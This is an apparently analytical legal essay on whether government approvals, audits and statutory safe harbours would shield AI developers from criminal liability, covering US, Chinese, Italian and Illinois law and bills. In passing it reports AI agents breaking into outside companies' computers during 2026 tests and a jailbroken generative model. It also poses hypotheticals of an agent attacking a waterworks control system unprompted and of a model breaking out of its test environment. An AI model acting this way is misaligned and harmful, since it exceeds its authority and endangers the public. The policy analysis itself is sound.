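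If Wang had filed the real prompt and officials had approved it, he could have argued that the competent authority had read his instructions and seen nothing criminal in them. That would have been a strong argument on intent, though such an approval is hard to imagine. If he had filed a milder prompt and replaced it a week later, his position would have been much like Volkswagen's, with an approval for a product he was not selling. A developer can rewrite a prompt in minutes, so a filing protects its holder only while the service still matches it.

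In a second case, a court in Zhejiang province sentenced six people who had altered a generative model to get around its safety controls and then sold the obscene images and videos it made, according to OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026). The court did not need the reasoning above because the defendants had made the images themselves rather than only supplying the tool.

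Chinese rules have since become more specific. Standards introduced in November 2025 require providers to filter illegal content and ensure that models refuse requests clearly meant to elicit it. Separate measures for humanlike companion services took effect on 15 July 2026, as Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun. A company that follows these rules will have better evidence of care than AlienChat's makers could have had in 2023. Zhou's complaint that officials should have started with a warning therefore has some force for his client, but it will have less for later defendants.

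### Florida's proposed offence

In response to the obstacles in Florida, Uthmeier proposed a new statute on 8 September 2026. It would impose criminal penalties on any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that participates in a crime. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that his office did not specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that he spoke at the press conference of asking how aware executives were of the crimes, which suggests that fault would matter at least to the investigation. The penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. Unless the governor or legislators call a special session, the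 legislature cannot consider a bill before March 2027, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

How much a permit helps depends on what prosecutors must prove, which is still unspecified. If the legislature requires proof that managers knew of the danger, an approval based on full disclosure would help them argue that they believed the system was safe. If participation in a crime is enough, an approval would not affect guilt and could at most persuade a judge to reduce the fine.

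### Treating the AI as an employee

Under a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, the conduct of any AI system that a company controls and benefits from would count as the company's own, as employees' conduct ordinarily does in criminal law. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and former lawyer, summarises the proposal in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026). He calls it elegant but objects that it ignores the quality of the company's precautions, and he thinks a pattern may be difficult to prove.

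The Florida case illustrates the second difficulty. One user's chat records are not a pattern, and even if other attackers had received similar help, the prosecutor would still have to use that pattern to prove a wish for the attacks to succeed, which complicity requires. The proposal would work better for a crime that the AI itself commits, such as hacking. During tests in 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into outside companies' computers, and a human who did the same would have committed several offences.

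Under this proposal, a developer could not avoid liability by using a permit to show that it took care, because liability would not depend on care. An employer cannot escape liability for an employee's fraud by showing that the employee had passed an official exam, and a developer could not escape it by showing that its AI had been certified as well behaved. A permit would still matter if it made the conduct itself lawful, as a discharge permit does.

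### Slabe's offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe prefers a new offence modelled on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In Slabe's version, the prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant had developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, but not that the AI or any employee knew or intended anything. Deployment would include internal use, which matters because the 2026 break-ins happened during the companies' own tests. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to stop the system from causing, assisting or encouraging such harm.

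He would put this burden on the company because it has the evidence and because American law already puts a similar burden on individuals. In *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers for violations by their staff, subject to a defence for an officer who was powerless to prevent them. Slabe rejects liability without any such defence, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses and could deter useful work. Krook goes further and would apply strict liability to developers for public harm and systemic risks. Since strict liability does not depend on fault, a permit would not help a developer's defence unless the statute gave it some effect.

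The main objection to Slabe's proposed offence is its uncertainty. He writes that a responsible developer would have little to worry about, but a jury would decide what was "reasonable" only after someone had been hurt. In the Florida shooting case, the prosecutor would no longer need to find a guilty employee. OpenAI would have to publicly defend its system for spotting threats, with documents. The first argument at trial would be over whether answers available in a gun manual had materially contributed to the deaths, and OpenAI might win it.

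A permit would be most useful here, because the trial would be about precautions. An agency's approval would be good evidence for the defence if the agency had examined the precaution that failed. But if a regulator tested and approved a model's refusals to help with bomb-making, and the model later broke into a hospital's computers, the approval would not show that the company had taken precautions against hacking. It also would not protect a company that ignored warnings after release, since due diligence continues after approval. Slabe's defence does not make official approval conclusive, so a prosecutor could still show that the company knew more than the agency did.

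### Italy's offence of omitted safety measures

Italy's general law on AI, Law 132/2025, came into force in October 2025 and gave the government twelve months to create new offences by decree. One would be failing to adopt or update safety measures when making, marketing or professionally using AI systems, where the failure creates a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. The offence would not require actual harm, and either intent or negligence would be enough. It does not exist until the government adopts a decree, which must stay within these terms.

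This offence would not require a death, so the prosecutor would not have to trace a particular death to a particular answer. The prosecutor would also not have to establish whose intent the AI's words expressed, because the offence lies in what people at the company failed to do. Parliament also told the government to clarify when individuals and companies are responsible for AI-related offences, taking into account how much control they actually had. A developer who had lost control of a model after publishing it might therefore have a defence that a company running its own chatbot would not.

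An approval would be direct evidence that the developer had adopted the required measures on the day the agency checked them, but the duty to update weakens that evidence over time. If a developer obtained approval in January and learned in June that users had found a way around its safeguards, the approval would not excuse leaving the gap open in December. Italian judges are unlikely to read the duty generously to defendants, given the Court of Cassation's 2018 ruling that obeying every safety rule may not be enough. A decree could tie the safety measures to a published list, such as the requirements of the EU's AI Act. A developer that met the list would then be much safer, but prosecutors could no longer act on dangers the list did not cover.

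## Government approval of frontier AI models in the United States

By the summer of 2026, while Florida was investigating OpenAI, the federal government was in practice deciding when the most capable models could be released to the public, although Congress had passed no law giving it that power. OpenAI delayed a launch at the government's request. But a company that relied on such an approval in criminal court would have much less protection than a factory with a discharge permit.

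### How approval began without a licensing law

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had unprecedented hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for frontier models. Under one clause, the order could not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes the clause and argues that the administration contradicted it within two weeks.

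On 12 June the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls, which restrict the goods and technology that may go to foreigners. The public lost access to both models.

OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June. The company said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At their request, it was starting with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners", and it had told the government who was taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

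In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that executives of the leading AI companies signed a safety accord with Trump on 29 September, after he had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. Congress passed no AI safety legislation, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two such bills.

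The White House then set up a Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The administration can defend this record by pointing out that Mythos was a real danger, export controls were already available, and Congress had not produced anything better. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The companies also benefit from showing officials a model early because they learn of any objection before the launch, which they had a strong reason to want after June.

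### What a green light is worth in court

Suppose a developer shows a new model to federal officials in May and, with their agreement, releases it to the public in July. In October a man in Ohio uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and two patients die. An Ohio prosecutor charges the developer with reckless homicide.

The approval does not remove any element of that crime, and no statute gives AI models a permit shield. The developer would also struggle to argue that federal policy displaces Ohio's criminal law. In the Chicago Magnet Wire case, a comprehensive federal statute on workplace safety did not stop Illinois prosecutors, and here Congress has not legislated at all. The company would also find it hard to call its approval a licence, because the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

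An approval would be a nearly complete defence to a federal charge of breaking export controls, but that defence would not help a company charged with killing someone. Wilfully breaking export controls is a crime, and a company that has the government's permission to supply a controlled model does not break them by supplying it.

The approval is more useful as evidence that the developer took care. Government testers may know things about hacking that no private company does. If they attacked the model's safeguards for weeks and thought them adequate, a jury could reasonably doubt that the managers were reckless. But the developer has to prove what the officials tested, and the administration has not published the standards. Officials may also refuse to testify about secret work. If they tested only whether the model could help to build biological weapons, their approval is not evidence that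 the developer took care to prevent cyberattacks on hospitals.

A reliance defence is even harder to establish. The Pennsylvania chemical company could point to published regulations, but approval of a launch means that officials do not object to it and does not cover homicide law. In *Raley* and *Cox*, the officials and the prosecutors also belonged to the same state. Here the approval is federal, and Ohio made no promise to the developer. The argument would be stronger in a federal prosecution, but the company would still need a statement that its conduct was lawful.

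### The case for giving the approval more weight

The best opposing argument starts from the claim that the system is voluntary in name only. After the government took one company's models away from the public, the next company could hardly refuse a request. If officials examined the model, influenced who could use it first and agreed to its release date, they did everything a licensing agency does. The developer obeyed, and it seems unfair to prosecute it for a release that the government controlled. Critics who call the system licensing in all but name strengthen this defence, since they should also accept that its approvals are effectively licences.

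The same point can be made on constitutional grounds. National security is a federal responsibility, and federal officials may have decided that the country needed the model despite its risks. If state juries could still convict the developer for releasing it, any state could override that decision.

The second argument is weaker. The government allowed the release but did not order it, so a developer that doubted its safeguards could have waited without disobeying the government. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed a patient to win damages under state law from a drug maker, even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's warning label under a detailed statute. That was a civil case, but it is difficult to see why an unpublished approval with no statute behind it should override state law more easily.

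The fairness argument is strong when officials examined the risk and accepted it. A prosecutor should hesitate to call managers reckless for agreeing with the government's experts, and a jury might well acquit them. The argument fails if the managers knew something the officials did not, such as an internal test in which the model had broken into a simulated hospital, because the officials then did not judge the real danger. Approval can therefore be good evidence against recklessness, but it does not act as a permit shield.

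### MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER

Three bills from late 2026 would write approval or testing into law. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act in November. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

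| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What release requires | Government approval | Meeting federal safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
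| Sponsors | A Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat |

MONITOR comes closest to the permits that factories hold. An approved developer would have a clear defense to a charge of releasing a model without approval. Any further protection would depend on Congress adding a clause like the Clean Water Act's permit shield. Even with that clause, the developer could face a state homicide charge.

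The SAFE AI draft would probably produce better evidence, because government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them. It also includes liability rules for unintended actions that a model takes against third parties. Criminal prosecutors have the most trouble with these cases, because nobody at the company intended the harm. If liability does not depend on care, passing the tests would not protect the developer from it. The sponsors promise civil penalties and describe the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

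The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable, because most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, developers' legal position would mostly stay the same until the summer of 2028. The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately.

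The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no federal safety standard. A developer could show that verifiers had examined its precautions, but not that it had met such a standard.

### What the July version of FRONTIER made criminal

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Congresswoman Lori Trahan introduced the first version of FRONTIER in July. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version from Trahan's office shows how Congress might divide civil from criminal liability.

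Under the July bill, a developer of large models had to publish a safety framework, follow it, undergo a yearly audit and report serious incidents. Breaking these duties carried a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict, by emergency order, a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The only crimes in the bill's summary were "willful violations" of such an order, so managers who knowingly ignored one risked prosecution.

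The bill also prohibited companies from knowingly making inaccurate statements in the reports they had to publish about new models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty was again civil, whereas Britain's self-driving law makes it a crime to give false safety information. If a company lied to officials, American prosecutors could still use general fraud and false-statement law, as they did against Boeing and Cruise.

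The summary lists no defence for a developer that complied. It preserves "generally applicable laws", which would include laws against homicide and manslaughter. Under the July bill, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. This restriction was aimed at statutes in California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Florida's proposed penalties for companies whose AI takes part in a crime fall outside those categories, so the bill would probably not have affected them.

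Compliance with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could prove only a limited amount because the bill defined catastrophic risk narrowly. A risk counted as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition excluded cases where the model only gave out information that was publicly accessible elsewhere. The Florida State University shooting was below the threshold, and OpenAI's defence of ChatGPT's answers would fit the exclusion. A developer could therefore have passed every assessment under the bill without anyone checking how its chatbot answered a user planning a shooting.

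For larger disasters, a favourable assessment would be valuable evidence about whether the managers were at fault. Recklessness involves taking an unjustified risk, and the assessors had to consider whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. But the assessors are private organisations with a government licence, and their opinion is not an official statement that the conduct is lawful. A developer that relied on the assessment could use it as some evidence of care, but would have almost no reliance defence.

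### From overriding state law to leaving it in place

During 2026, congressional proposals moved away from overriding state AI laws. A June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the forerunner of FRONTIER, would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping override made it harmful on balance. A September Senate draft also overrode state AI laws, and it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of the three bills under consideration in December overrides stronger state laws.

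None of these proposals was mainly about crime, but they could affect prosecutions. A broad federal override would have given developers a statutory clause to support the argument that failed in Chicago Magnet Wire, that federal law preempts state criminal charges. A court might still have let a homicide charge proceed, because a homicide statute is not an "AI law". The preemption argument would be much harder to make under the December bills.

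Companies can fairly object that a developer that satisfies the federal regulator might still face different duties in California and New York and a prosecutor in Florida, whereas a single national rule would tell it what to do. Congress gave polluters a permit shield for the same reason, but that shield came with a permit that set specific limits on discharges. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, so it offers little that could replace state law.

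Not all developers ask for protection. OpenAI's June policy blueprint accepted liability for severe harms without a blanket safe harbour, a general exemption for companies that follow the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves others to develop a workable standard. The concession is still notable because a bill in Illinois, discussed next, would exempt compliant developers.

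Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers in the autumn that would limit government action against a model to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that this would arguably make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is now. Anthropic has an understandable interest in limiting the government's power, since an order in June removed its models from public use. But the limit would also protect a careless competitor whose model was dangerous but did not threaten an imminent catastrophe.

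### Political favour in secret approvals

The Center for American Progress worries most about who benefits when the rules are not public. In one of its hypothetical cases, an administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to a powerful model before an election, and leaves out the Democrats. In another, a president holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. In an actual case, the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over an attempt to label the company a supply chain risk when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models.

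This does not prove political retaliation, since Mythos's abilities worried people with no stake in that dispute. The case against the administration is incomplete under Carpenter and Moss's test of intent and success. Secrecy makes it hard to complete that case and equally hard to show that the administration is innocent.

This secrecy could hurt an honest company in a criminal trial. Suppose officials tested its model thoroughly and approved it on the merits, but the prosecutor points out that the chief executive had dined with the president and given money to his causes. Without a published standard or a written decision, the company cannot easily show that officials approved the model because it passed their tests and not as a favour. A refusal would be just as ambiguous. If officials withheld approval out of spite and the company released the model anyway, a prosecutor could later present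 the refusal as an official warning that the managers had ignored.

The Center wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever the government restricts a model. The July FRONTIER bill included much of this. A final emergency order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court. Congress would receive every order. According to the summary, this process would be the "exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model" on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Department could not have used export controls for that purpose.

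These safeguards protect companies from unfair treatment by the government, but they do much less to prevent favouritism, which is more worrying for anyone a model might hurt. A Secretary who decides to leave a friend's dangerous model alone issues no order, so there is no written finding and nothing for a court to review. A licensing law such as MONITOR could do better if it required the regulator to publish its reasons for granting approval as well as for refusing it.

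### Auditors whom the developer hires

Hiring external auditors, as the SI Force requires, raises the same conflict of interest as Boeing's delegated certification. Only about five companies build frontier models, so losing one as a client would hurt an auditor.

Under the July bill, neither a developer nor its compliance auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay for the audit but could not make "any payment, or the amount of any payment" depend on the result. The largest developers also had to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor checked whether the company followed its own safety framework, while the IVO judged whether the framework was good enough.

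An IVO had to show its independence from the AI industry to get a licence. At least every six months, it reported to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a softer draft first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it had 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. It could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored.

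Supporters think this is the right way to regulate a technology that changes quickly. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards in the law itself. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, called for a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes. Industry is less enthusiastic. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes NetChoice, a technology trade group, as saying of the June draft that aggressive audits and data-sharing could endanger companies' trade secrets.

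Freedman's argument is weakest on competition between verifiers. The developer would still choose its verifier, and verifiers competing for five customers might try to win them by being lenient. The threat of losing a licence deters this only if bad verification is discovered. Disasters that kill 50 people are rare, so a lenient verifier could earn fees for years before being exposed.

Alternatively, the government could do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, with so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. It also warns that any requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The SAFE AI draft's resident evaluators would not depend on a developer's fees, but officials who work inside a company every day are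 also vulnerable to capture. They would also answer to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls.

Schiff has written in favour of "truly independent monitors" inside the companies. In a criminal case, a favourable report from a monitor that the developer picked is weak evidence of care, because a prosecutor would question who paid for it, but an unfavourable report is strong evidence against the developer whoever paid. For example, if a verifier warned in writing in March that a model could break out of its test environment, and managers put off the fix until after a harmful break-out in June, the dated warning would show that they knew of the risk. Lawyers advising a developer on which auditor to hire by 31 December will understand this.

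## The Illinois bill to exempt compliant AI developers from liability

Senate Bill 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in Illinois on 4 February 2026, would have freed developers of frontier models from liability for some of the worst harms their models could cause, provided they published a safety plan and followed it. Under the federal bills of late 2026, by contrast, a developer that met every requirement could still face a lawsuit or a state prosecution. Like the Taranto decree, the Illinois bill offered statutory immunity for compliance, which removes liability from anyone who follows specified rules. Under the Illinois bill, however, each developer would have written its own plan, although the government had approved the plan at Taranto.

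### Which harms the bill covered

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. The exemption applies only to "critical harms", which must involve the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage.

The harm must also come about in one of two ways. Either the model caused or materially enabled it through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

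The bill's threshold, like the one in the July FRONTIER bill, is far too high to include the Florida State University shooting. An attack in which someone used a model to shut down a hospital would also fall outside the definition, however many patients died, because a human directed it. The exemption would apply if a terrorist used a model to make a nerve agent, or if an AI agent broke into a power company's computers without human direction and blacked out a city.

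Under the bill's threshold, if an AI agent acting alone seriously injures 99 people, each of them can sue the developer for negligence, but if it injures 100, none of them can, as long as the developer met the bill's conditions. This would give the developer a reason to show that more people were hurt.

The usual argument for protecting companies from catastrophic claims is that one disaster could bankrupt them, while insurance can cover smaller accidents. Congress accepted a version of this argument for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. That law now requires reactor operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, whereas SB 3444 required no insurance and created no fund.

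### What a developer had to do

A developer would lose the exemption if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would also have to publish a safety and security protocol, follow that protocol before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release.

The bill lists the topics the protocol must cover, including tests for foreseeable critical harms, the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, precautions, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. It sets no minimum standard for any of them. One topic is "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors, so a developer could satisfy it by writing that it uses none. The developer could also redact trade secrets. The transparency report must summarise the test results and the steps taken in response, but the bill does not require the results to be good. It also does not require any official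 to read either document.

The bill required the developer to follow the protocol only "prior to the release". The developer had to describe how it would monitor a model in use, but it could stop monitoring a week after launch and keep the exemption, unless stopping was reckless.

A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. This exception makes sense for a minor update. The earlier model must have had its own evaluation, so a company could not compare its fifth model with an untested fourth. But the developer would make the comparison itself, and nobody would check it until after a disaster.

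### Two ways to count as compliant

A developer that had written a broadly similar protocol could also count as compliant by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. The bill did not require the developer to show that it had met those requirements.

The other route was an agreement with a US federal agency. The developer had to give the agency access to its frontier models, help evaluate them, and let the government release information about evaluations of publicly available models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) lists five companies that have testing agreements with CAISI, the federal testing body: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. If those agreements meet the bill's terms, most of the leading American developers could have used this route immediately.

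Such an agreement is much less than a permit because it commits the agency to test the model but not to approve it. A developer whose model did badly on the government's tests would still have counted as compliant. The bill's best protection against abuse was the recklessness limit, since a bad test result would show that the managers knew of the danger.

Even that limit is open to challenge. The bill deems such a developer to have complied with the whole of subsection (a), which includes the words about intent and recklessness. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that a developer who signs the agreement is also deemed not to have acted intentionally or recklessly, a reading that one more phrase in the bill would have ruled out. The argument is strained, because a company complies with requirements to publish and test, while recklessness is a state of mind.

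A developer using the federal route would have had to certify the agreement to the state's attorney general. A false certification would have violated the Act, but the bill set no penalty for it and did not make the developer forfeit the exemption.

### Whether "held liable" covers a criminal charge

Under the bill's central clause, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms". The word "civil" does not appear in the bill. A company charged over a disaster could argue that the clause also covers criminal liability, because a convicted defendant has been held liable in the plain sense of the word and courts should resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

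The narrower reading, that the bill exempts developers only from civil liability, is more likely. Courts usually call civil defendants liable and criminal defendants guilty, and the bill describes itself as an act "concerning business". Its drafters wrote "criminal offense" where they meant crime, as in the definition of critical harm. Judges would also expect a legislature that wanted to block homicide charges to do so openly, as the Italian government did at Taranto. In the Chicago Magnet Wire case, the Illinois Supreme Court refused to infer from a federal safety statute that employers were immune from state prosecution.

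The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), a federal bill, avoids the problem by referring to "immunity from civil liability" in its full title.

### A negligent release and a reckless one

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that maintains software for businesses. While unsupervised, the agent breaks into a water company's control system to finish a task and disrupts the chlorine dosing, killing three people and seriously injuring 120. A human who did this would have committed a crime, so the event is a critical harm under the bill.

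In the first version, the developer had followed its published protocol, which covered weapons and attacks requested by users. It had never tested whether the agent would attack a system without being asked. A careful company would have tested for this, because AI agents had already broken into outside computers during tests in 2026. A prosecutor charges the developer with negligent homicide. The bill bars the charge if "held liable" is read broadly. If the phrase is read narrowly, the charge can proceed, and the developer can use its protocol only as evidence that it took care.

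In the second version, an internal test in March showed the agent breaking into a simulated waterworks, and managers who had read the result released the agent in April. On either reading, the exemption would not block a charge of reckless homicide, because it does not protect a developer that recklessly caused the harm. The defence would probably say that the managers knew the agent might break into a computer but never imagined 120 casualties. The bill does not make clear whether recklessness must extend to the scale of the harm. A jury might decide that managers who knew the agent could break into a waterworks also knew that many people drink the water.

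How broadly the bill is read would rarely decide a homicide case in Illinois, because the state's ordinary charge for an unintended killing, involuntary manslaughter, already requires recklessness. The broad reading would matter more for lesser crimes that require only negligence or no fault. It would not bind federal prosecutors or those of other states.

The bill might not protect managers. It covers a "developer", defined as a person or organisation that trained a frontier model or initiated its training. An executive who approved the release might not fit that definition, so even on the broad reading the company could be exempt while the executive faced a charge. The Taranto decree, by contrast, expressly protected the commissioner's delegates. For the company, the main effect of SB 3444 would have been to end civil negligence suits by the 120 injured people and the three families.

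### Who supported it, and what happened to it

OpenAI backed the bill in the spring. Its spokesperson told Wired that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the exemption, which did not cover recklessness and probably did not cover criminal liability.

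Two law professors criticised the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that fault typically does not matter when companies engage in highly dangerous activities, and that it would be very hard to prove a developer had caused harm intentionally. The second point is weaker, because a victim could also defeat the exemption by proving recklessness. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would give very little in return for "near total protection" from liability for extreme events.

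In May OpenAI changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony in which the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had supported the bill as a step towards harmonised national standards and had stayed silent on the exemption, which some people took for an endorsement.

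This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 did not require developers to publish a protocol, and those that published nothing would only have lost the exemption. Without the exemption, very little of the bill remains. The bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer. Still, OpenAI kept to its new position in its June policy blueprint.

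The bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026), shows three extensions of the committee deadline before the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists that as the last action. Unless senators revive it, the bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

### The law Illinois passed instead

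OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a rival bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Capitol News Illinois, he said that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests".

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also relies on safety plans that developers write themselves, but it makes them compulsory. From 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the Act, and can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

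Complying with the Act does not give a developer immunity. Under section 30, the Act's duties add to those in other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. The people poisoned in the waterworks example could still sue for negligence, and a prosecutor could still bring any charge that the criminal law allows. The Act also requires reports and records that give a prosecutor useful evidence. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, and must keep the full audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

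SB 315 deems developers compliant if they meet a federal standard the state has designated as equivalent. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the similar provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting, whereas Illinois also requires the federal standard to match its rules on risk assessment and independent audits. Meeting the federal standard counts as compliance only with SB 315, and a developer that chooses this route but falls short of the standard commits a violation.

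The closest thing to a permit in SB 315 is a disclosure statement that lists a developer's owners and contacts. From 1 January 2027, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement. The state emergency management agency collects these statements but does not judge the models, so a developer could not cite its statement as an official judgment that a model was safe.

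### California's certificate and the federal RISE Act

In its March 2025 version, California's SB 813 offered developers civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model or application that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The attorney general would have designated the certifying bodies. The law firm Pillsbury describes the protection as an affirmative defence to certain civil claims, so the developer would have had to raise and prove it. Certification would have been voluntary, and the certifying bodies' standards would have been public. A developer that stopped meeting them could have lost its certificate, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author.

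This design addresses the main objection to SB 3444, because someone other than the developer sets the standard and checks the model. But the private certifier could itself be lenient, and its approval would bring immunity. Boeing's employees could not grant immunity when they certified aircraft for the FAA.

California enacted a bill with a different focus. The legislature passed it on 30 August 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 813* lists it as law from 9 September under the title "Independent verification organizations". According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, the bill sets up a system for designating outside organisations that test whether safety measures work as intended. In a criminal trial, their assessments would count for about as much as those of the verifiers in the federal bills.

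The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would protect developers only when licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their systems at work. To qualify, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, a developer must publish a model card, which describes the model, and a specification of how the model should behave, and must explain its limitations and known failures to professionals. The developer must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new material failure. The protection does not cover reckless or wilful conduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

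The 30-day rule, which SB 3444 lacked, is the most useful idea in these bills because it ties immunity to what the developer learns after release. If a hospital reports in May that a model confuses two drugs, the developer cannot rely on the documents it published in January.

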